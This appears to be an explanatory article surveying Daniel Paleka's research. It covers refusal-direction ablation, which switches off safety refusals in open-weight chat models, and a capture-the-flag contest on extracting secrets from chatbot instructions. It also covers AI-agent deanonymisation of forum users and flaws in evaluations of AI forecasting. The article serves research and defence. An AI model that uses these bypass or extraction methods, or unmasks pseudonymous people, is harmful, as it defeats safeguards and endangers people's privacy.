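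Logits can still leak other information. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) found in *What do your logits know?* that when a model answers a question about an image, its top logits can reveal details of the image unrelated to the question. Hiding the logits entirely does not fully prevent leaks either. Chen and Gong (2026) recovered a small model's complete output layer, again up to a linear transformation, by observing only which tokens it chose, as they report in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*.

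### A direction for refusal

Paleka had a smaller part in another much-discussed paper, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). It studied what happens in a chat model's activations when the model refuses a harmful request.

A token's list of activations defines a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in this space is given by another list of the same length. Many researchers think that models represent concepts as directions, so that the further a point lies along the direction for "positive sentiment", the more strongly the model represents the text as positive.

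Arditi and colleagues found a direction for refusal by recording a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests, averaging each set, and subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one. The topics and wording of individual requests mostly average out, while whatever separates harmful requests from harmless ones remains. If activations had only two numbers, and the averages were (5, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones, the difference would be (4, 0), which points along the first axis. Erasing that direction would mean setting the first number to zero and leaving the second unchanged.

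A difference between averages does not show that the direction causes refusal, so the researchers tested the effects of erasing it and adding it. They used 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. With the direction erased, they refused far fewer and often produced unsafe text. When the researchers added the direction while the models processed 100 harmless requests, the models refused those too. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

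Erasing the direction did little other damage. For the largest model in each family, scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. This may be because some of its questions, such as those on conspiracy theories, are close to subjects models refuse to discuss.

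Paleka contributed to those checks. According to the paper's statement of contributions, he helped evaluate the models' coherence, investigated how the altered models behaved, suggested more thorough tests and helped with the writing. Andy Arditi led the project and discovered that erasing one direction bypasses refusal. Nina Panickssery had first proposed looking for such a direction.

For models whose weights anyone can download, the result means that training a model to refuse is not a dependable barrier to misuse.

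### One direction or several

The experiments show that changing one direction is enough to switch refusal off or on in these models, but not that it is the only direction with this effect or that it represents refusal. Arditi and colleagues called their result an existence proof and said the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead.

Some of the paper's own results also suggest that refusal depends on more than this direction. With the direction removed, Llama 2 70B gave harmful responses to 62.9% of requests in a standard test, but to only 4.4% when it also received its default system prompt, standing instructions that include safety rules. The Qwen models showed no such gap. Further tests suggested that the wording of the instructions did not fully explain this difference between the models.

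Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) later searched for directions by optimisation instead of comparing averages. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, they found cones of directions that control refusal. Such a cone contains every mixture of a few basic directions with positive weights, so it holds infinitely many directions, each of which can do what Arditi's single direction did.

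Zhao and colleagues (2025), whose work *Minionese* also describes, found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, which the original method could have mixed together. They found the harmfulness direction at the end of the user's request and the refusal direction in the tokens that follow it. Some jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) suppressed the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful.

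If models represent refusal and harmfulness separately, two earlier findings that seemed to disagree may both be right. Arditi and colleagues found that a meaningless string of text that stops Qwen 1.8B from refusing also strongly suppresses the refusal direction they had identified. A 2023 study found that such strings barely change a model's representation of harmfulness. The separation would also be useful for defence, because a monitor that reads the harmfulness signal might catch a request that the model fails to refuse. However, Arditi's result comes from one string and one small model.

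Models also refuse for different reasons. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal, including requests that break safety rules, requests beyond the model's abilities and requests too vague to answer. Each category had its own direction, and the safety-related ones resembled each other more than they resembled the rest. Yet pushing a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing what it should and refusing too much. The study attributes this to a core of features common to all refusals, plus others that shape how the model refuses.

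One well-chosen direction is enough to change whether a model refuses, but describing refusal as a "single" direction oversimplifies how models represent it.

### A competition to protect a secret

Attackers who cannot access a model's weights have to work through conversation. Paleka, Edoardo Debenedetti and Javier Rando contributed equally to a competition that tested how well developers can defend against such attacks. It was held at SaTML 2024, a conference on secure machine learning, and *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

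The organisers put a six-character secret into a chatbot's instructions. In the first phase, teams tried to stop the chatbot from revealing it. They could add instructions, a filter written in ordinary code and a second language model that edited the output. Each defence also had to leave the chatbot useful for other tasks. In the second phase, teams tried to extract the secrets other teams were protecting. The chatbots ran on GPT-3.5 or Llama 2 70B.

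Of the 163 teams that registered, 39 submitted 72 defences, and 44 of these passed the usefulness test. Attackers held 137,063 conversations with them. Only 4% of the conversations yielded a secret, but each of the 44 defences failed at least once.

The best attackers adapted to each defence. For example, all three winning defences hid decoy secrets in the instructions, and attackers learned to recognise and discount the decoys. Attackers also succeeded more often in longer conversations, sending four or more messages in 15% of successful conversations but only about 6% of unsuccessful ones. A test that tries a fixed list of single messages would therefore make many defences look stronger than they are. Like the Stable Diffusion filter, these defences depended partly on their makers guessing what they would need to block.

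The competition had a clearer measure of success than most tests of language model security, because a secret either leaks or does not. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, a position paper from Tramèr's group that Paleka did not co-author, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note that "harmful output" has no such clear definition. Researchers often use another language model to judge the output, but attacks can fool the judge as well. Rando and colleagues warn that another decade of work on vaguer problems may bring little progress, since a decade of work has not solved even the well-defined problem of small changes to images that fool classifiers. They recommend that researchers who want scientific understanding choose narrow, formally defined problems.

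Paleka was also one of many co-authors of *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a research agenda that describes 18 challenges and poses more than 200 research questions. The challenges cover scientific understanding of language models, methods for developing and deploying them, and their effects on society.

### Identifying anonymous users

Paleka and Simon Lermen contributed equally to a 2026 study of online deanonymisation that tested whether language models can work out who is behind a pseudonymous account.

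Lermen and colleagues tested whether an AI agent with web access could identify 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the users' writing before giving it to the agent. The agent named 226 users correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for nearly all the rest. Each attempt cost $1 to $4. The agent also examined partly redacted interviews with 33 scientists, which Anthropic had published. It appeared to identify nine of them, although the researchers had to judge the matches by hand and could not be certain.

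A larger experiment started instead from 987 people with known LinkedIn profiles and looked for their Hacker News accounts among about 89,000 candidates. When tuned so that 99% of its answers were right, the system found 45.1% of the accounts. An older method based on structured data, adapted from an attack on anonymous Netflix ratings, found 0.1%.

People who wrote more were easier to identify. The researchers took Reddit users who discuss films, split each user's posts into two artificial accounts, and tried to match the pairs. At 90% accuracy, they matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned only one film in both halves and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

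These rates probably overstate the danger to careful users. People who link to their LinkedIn page are not trying to hide, and two halves of one account resemble each other more than a person's public and secret accounts would. Every person in these matching experiments also had a true match among the candidates. If most people had none, a larger share of the system's answers would be wrong. The researchers acknowledge these biases, which are hard to avoid because nobody can check the answer for people who have stayed anonymous. For ethical reasons, they did not try to unmask truly pseudonymous accounts on Hacker News or Reddit, and they did not publish their agent or its exact prompts.

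A skilled investigator would notice the same clues, but might need hours for each person. Many people who post under a pseudonym have relied on nobody bothering to spend that time, and Lermen and colleagues conclude that this no longer protects them. The usual advice for structured data such as film ratings is not to release it at all. That advice doesn't work for a forum, because a forum consists of what its members write, so the researchers call on platforms and users to reconsider how much privacy a pseudonym can offer.

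## The newsletter and the critique of AI forecasting claims, 2022 to 2026

Paleka also writes a newsletter about AI for a wider audience. It was formerly called "AI Safety Takes" and summarized recent safety research. It is now called "Daniel Paleka's Newsletter", and its latest issues are essays. Its motto is "AI research and making the future go well". Reletter listed 35 issues by June 2026, all free.

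In the most recent issue, from late 2025, Paleka argues for writing in public. He says the newsletter has improved his life and work, and that he keeps meeting people with very interesting ideas who never write them down. He also proposed a prize for people who provide public goods on the internet, in a post on the Progress Forum, a discussion site about technological and social progress. His examples included the aviation site The Aviation Herald and the writers Gwern and Lilian Weng. He replied to the objection that such people should start companies instead, saying that markets fail to reward much of the value they create.

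His forum comments also explain why he puts safety ahead of progress in general. He compared AI to a newly discovered metal that will make nearly all other ores obsolete in less than half a human lifetime. Because he expected AI to solve most existing problems by default, he thought reducing the chance of things going wrong was more useful than speeding up work in fields that AI would soon overtake. He acknowledged that AI progress might stall, but did not think this was the most likely outcome.

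In late 2025, Paleka's newsletter included a list of things to be thankful for. One was that OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, still offered the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model before any training as a chatbot. Paleka noted that offering it made no economic sense. No provider has served the model on OpenRouter since 16 April 2026, according to the service's *Llama 3.1 405B (base)* page.

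Three of the newsletter's last five issues deal with forecasting or reinforcement learning, a training method that people now use to improve forecasters. These three issues appeared after a paper in which Paleka and three colleagues questioned how researchers measure forecasting skill.

### How a test on past events can leak the answers

Several papers in 2024 reported that language models forecast about as well as people, or better. One, by Schoenegger and colleagues, compared a group of language models with a human crowd. In *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* (2024), Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues objected that this study used only 31 questions and treated two groups as equally good if their Brier scores differed by no more than 0.081.

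A rough calculation shows why 31 questions are too few. Suppose every event has a true probability of 70%, and one forecaster always answers 70% while another always answers 60%. The first forecaster's Brier score will be better by 0.01 on average, but the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.09. The average gap would reach twice its standard error only after more than 300 independent questions.

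*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) made a broader case for caution. Shashwat Goel, of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, and Paleka contributed equally to the paper, which they wrote with Jonas Geiping and Tramèr. It appeared at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference.

The most reliable test of a forecaster is to ask about the future and wait, but this can take years. Researchers therefore usually rely on backtesting, in which they ask a model about events that have already happened while trying to restrict it to what people knew at some earlier date. Paleka and colleagues found several ways for later information to reach the model, a problem they call temporal leakage.

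The choice of questions can reveal the answer. Suppose a researcher in 2025 gives a model a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the model can infer that the answer is no from the test's date and the fact that every question in it already has an answer.

This happens in real data sets. Halawi and colleagues collected questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, including one on whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. Only a "yes" could have settled that question so early. At least 3.8% of their questions had this flaw, as did at least 10% in a data set by Tao and colleagues. Researchers can avoid it by keeping only questions that would already have resolved, whatever the answer.

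Another problem is that questions language models write from news articles can hint at their answers, because news mostly reports things that happened. Dai and colleagues' data set included a question about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a specific block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand, so the question suggests that the answer is yes. Paleka and colleagues estimated that over 90% of the questions in that data set were too specific in this way, though they called the judgement subjective.

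They also trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, to answer such questions without any news or search results. They report an accuracy of over 80% on Dai and colleagues' yes/no questions, where guessing would give 50%, and up to 80% on their four-choice questions, where it would give 25%. On questions from Metaculus and Manifold, the same approach reached only 55% and 59%. DeBERTa was probably picking up clues in the wording rather than forecasting.

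In the 2025 paper, Paleka and his co-authors criticised the news-based questions in his 2024 data set on the same grounds. They had added altered versions of the questions with the opposite answer, but now described this as only a partial fix. Their criticism is a reason to trust the 2024 results from market questions more than those from news questions.

### Search engines and training cutoffs

Many forecasting systems search the web, so a backtest has to hide pages from after the forecast date, which date filters do badly. When Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo with results limited to January–September 2024, they found a page dated 14 January that mentioned its Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced in October. Websites often update a page without changing its date, or show current headlines beside an old article.

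Even correctly dated pages can leak information, because today's search engine selects which ones appear. A search for "wuhan" limited to the period before December 2018 prominently returned results about the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic. A search for "October 7" limited to before 2022 returned articles about conflict in the Middle East, while "June 18" returned mostly neutral results about the date. These examples suggest leakage but don't prove it, since nobody can rerun the 2018 search engine for comparison. Older search methods or fixed archives of dated pages would reduce the problem, but they might find less useful material.

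Models may also have been trained on information about events after their official training cutoff. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 answered that it knew of no meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in 2023. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of their meeting, 15 November. The date might have been a guess, because newspapers were already discussing a November meeting in October. The safest approach is to test models only on events after their release, but companies replace models so quickly that this leaves few questions, most of them about the near future.

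### What a good score can hide

Even without leakage, a model can score well with little forecasting skill of its own. Many test questions come from prediction markets, where people's forecasts are public, so a model that finds those forecasts can match human performance by copying them. Paleka and colleagues suggest giving models the market price and measuring how much they improve on it.

Rankings can also reward gambling. Many questions about American politics in 2025 depended on who won the 2024 presidential election. A forecaster who treated one candidate's victory as certain had a good chance of beating everyone who allowed for both outcomes, and a similar chance of scoring very badly.

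The paper illustrates this with a hidden coin toss. If the coin lands heads, each of many later events happens with probability 2/3, and if it lands tails, with probability 1/3. An honest forecaster who cannot see the coin should answer 1/2 every time. The paper scores the forecasters with logarithms, but the Brier score gives the same ranking:

| Forecaster | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails | Average |
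|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers 2/3 | 0.222 | 0.333 | 0.278 |
| Always answers 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.278 |
| Always answers 1/2 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The honest forecaster has the best average score but will almost certainly lose to one of the gamblers if there are many events. Testing over several separate periods would expose the gamblers. It is unclear whether language models gamble like this, since their answers are often too inconsistent to reflect a single bet across many questions.

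The Brier score, where lower is better, also rewards skill on even-odds questions more than skill on rare events. Suppose half of 100 questions are about events with a 50% chance and half are about rare events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who answers with these probabilities would average 0.25 on the first half and 0.0475 on the second. One who predicts the rare events perfectly but does no better on the others scores (0.25 + 0) / 2 = 0.125. One who improves to 0.15 on the even-odds questions but does no better on the rare events scores (0.15 + 0.0475) / 2, or about 0.10. The second of these gets the better score, although the first may be far more useful to someone worried about disasters.

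Calibration, another common measure, is whether events given a 10% probability happen about 10% of the time. Suppose 100 cardinals are eligible to become pope. A forecaster who gives each a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but provides no useful information. If one of five front-runners wins, a forecaster who gave each of those five 10% and each of the others about 0.5% is more informative but worse calibrated, because one in five front-runners won rather than one in ten.

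Wrongly recorded outcomes are a further problem, much as wrong labels were in Paleka's 2022 theorem. The logarithmic score punishes confident errors severely, so a forecaster can score better by understating its confidence. In the paper's example, true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the test records each outcome wrongly with probability η. The forecaster then scores better by keeping its answers between 2η/(1 + 2η) and one minus that number. With 5% of outcomes wrong, that range is about 9% to 91%, even for events that are nearly certain.

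Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof that any of these flaws inflated earlier claims. Some flaws might help all models equally and leave the rankings unchanged. But their evidence shows that models can score well on backtests for reasons other than forecasting skill, so the burden of proof falls on anyone who claims human-level skill from a backtest alone. For strong claims, they recommend live tests in which a system tries to make a profit on prediction markets.

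### Training models to forecast

Researchers can use forecast scores to train models. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever led to the better attempts. In "What's the deal with RL and forecasting?", Paleka called prediction a tempting task for machine learning because it requires understanding the present world and reasoning about what causes it to change.

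The 2025 paper had pointed out that if a model trains on who won an election and then on who won the primaries before it, the first answer gives away part of the second. Training in date order avoids this, but then each question comes just after events the model has already trained on, so it is trained only in short-range forecasting.

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) took account of Paleka and his colleagues' warnings about leakage. The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. For each question, they picked a random date while the market was open and showed the model only headlines from before that date. They reported that the model matched or beat the accuracy of OpenAI's o1, with much better calibration. Restricting headlines by date does not rule out bias in which headlines the search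 service returned.

The method has since spread. Levy (2026) used it with a memory-saving training technique in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, and Thinking Machines published ready-made code in *Forecasting with RL*. The code rewards a model according to its Brier score and separates training questions from test questions by date.

### How much a model learns from each attempt

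Reinforcement learning seems wasteful because a long chain of reasoning may receive only a single right-or-wrong signal. In 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that it is even less efficient than people had thought. He compared it with pretraining, in which a model predicts the next word of a text and then sees the actual word. If a model completes "The sky is" with "halcyon", it learns from pretraining that the word should have been "blue", but from reinforcement learning only that "halcyon" was wrong.

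Patel measured the difference in bits, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. He calculated that if a model gives the right answer with probability p, seeing the right answer provides −log₂ p bits, while a right-or-wrong verdict provides −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits on average.

| Chance of a right answer | Bits from seeing the answer | Bits from a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.0002 |
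| 1 in 100 | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 in 10 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

He also assumed that each tenfold improvement in the success rate takes about the same amount of computing. A model that starts with almost no right answers would then spend most of its training learning very little from verdicts. Patel accepted that the few bits from reinforcement learning are especially valuable because they concern the task people want done.

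Paleka responded with an essay that Reletter lists as "Contra Dwarkesh on RL sample-efficiency via information theory". He had read the article with great interest but thought its main technical point was wrong.

Other readers raised specific objections. The last row of the table cannot be a fair comparison, because anyone who sees the right answer also learns whether the guess matched it, so a verdict on the guess can never provide more information than the answer. The error arises because the first formula covers only the case where the model's answer is right, while the second averages over right and wrong guesses. Suppose a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. On average, seeing the right answer provides 1.49 bits, and a verdict on one guess drawn with those probabilities provides 0.91.

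This correction makes reinforcement learning look worse, so it does not weaken Patel's criticism. His assumption about computing is more open to challenge. Some readers argued that going from 90% to 99% right may take as much computing as reaching 90%. In that case, a model would spend much more of its training where verdicts are informative.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* makes an argument similar to Patel's. Yet reinforcement learning works very well in practice, sometimes improving a model noticeably in as few as ten steps. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) offers an explanation that its author calls speculative. Most of the information in pretraining is irrelevant to any particular task, while every verdict in reinforcement learning is about success at the task. Training a model to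 imitate its own successful answers provides information at every word, but works less well than reinforcement learning. A few relevant bits can be enough if pretraining has already brought the model close to the skill it needs.

If this is right, counting bits is a poor way to predict how fast a capable model will improve. Forecasting is a harder case than mathematics, though, because whether a forecast proves correct depends partly on luck. Events correctly given a 70% chance will still fail to happen 30% of the time.

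### Good forecasts need good questions

*We should be scaling RL on forecasting* argues that a strongly superhuman forecaster would immediately let people and organisations make superhuman decisions, because they could forecast the results of each option. Another version of the essay, *Reinforcement Learning on Forecasting Will Give Us a Superhuman Forecaster*, says that training one requires a stored copy of the internet, much like the archives Paleka and his co-authors had recommended.

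Paleka was more cautious about the benefits. He thought AI might become much better at precise forecasting questions within a few years, but he titled his essay on the subject "Even superhuman AI forecasters are only as good as your questions". For example, a government choosing between two policies gains little from an excellent forecast of a statistic unrelated to its aims.

Some informal evidence suggests that language models have had trouble writing good forecasting questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by people it certifies as "Superforecasters", looked at questions that chatbots had written about an armed conflict. In *$1 Trillion into AI, and It Still Can’t Ask the Right Questions*, the company reported that Grok often proposed questions that nobody could answer until long after the fighting was over, which would be too late for policymakers.

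### Have AI systems caught up with the best forecasters?

Models have improved greatly since the 2024 claims. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested them on 464 Metaculus questions. The best models appeared to beat the human crowd but did significantly worse than a group of experts.

ForecastBench, a public benchmark that includes questions about future events, showed similar results. *AI forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say* reports that the median member of the public fell from second place to 22nd in the year to October 2025, as language models moved ahead. Superforecasters still led with a Brier score of 0.081, against 0.101 for GPT-4.5. Much stronger models have come out since, so this gap is weak evidence of how the best systems compare with superforecasters at the end of 2026.

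Small differences in score, such as 0.02, can reflect real skill. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a study in which prediction markets improved on a simple statistical model of sports results by only 0.4 percentage points. That was half the 0.8 points gained by adding the teams' win–loss records, a measure of how good they were, to a model based only on which team was playing at home.

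Live tournaments on Metaculus provide stronger evidence than backtests because nobody knows the outcomes when the AI systems answer, so leaky searches and wrong training cutoffs cannot help them. The systems can still copy human forecasts or rise in the rankings through lucky bets. *AI forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say* summarises results in which the AI systems came close to the combined forecast of Metaculus users but remained behind the site's selected experts, its "Pros".

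Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* argues that AI has now reached the top level of forecasting. In one example, two AI systems gave an event probabilities of 8.8% and 7%, and a human superforecaster gave it 5–10%, depending on how she read an ambiguity in the question. These forecasts were similar, but that doesn't show they were accurate. Astral Codex Ten also acknowledges that forecasting skill is hard to measure in absolute terms, because scores depend on the difficulty of the questions, so forecasters have to be compared with each other.

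Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* argues that AI systems have not yet been compared with the company's Superforecasters. Good Judgment has invited the leading AI developers to compete against them, and says none has accepted. It also objects to treating Metaculus Pros as equivalent to Superforecasters, because its own method combines the forecasts of a trained and diverse team. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but a direct contest on the same open questions would be a much better test than comparing scores from different questions.

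AI forecasting ability may also vary by subject. Warren Hatch, Good Judgment's chief executive, expects AI to excel at forecasting figures such as monthly inflation rates, according to *The Future Belongs To Four-Year-Olds*. An overall score can hide such differences. In the version of ForecastBench that Paleka and colleagues examined, 3,220 of the 6,402 questions came from one database of armed conflicts and followed two templates, both about whether the number of violent events in a country would rise. A system could do very well on those questions by extrapolating statistics and still be poor at predicting an election or a peace agreement.
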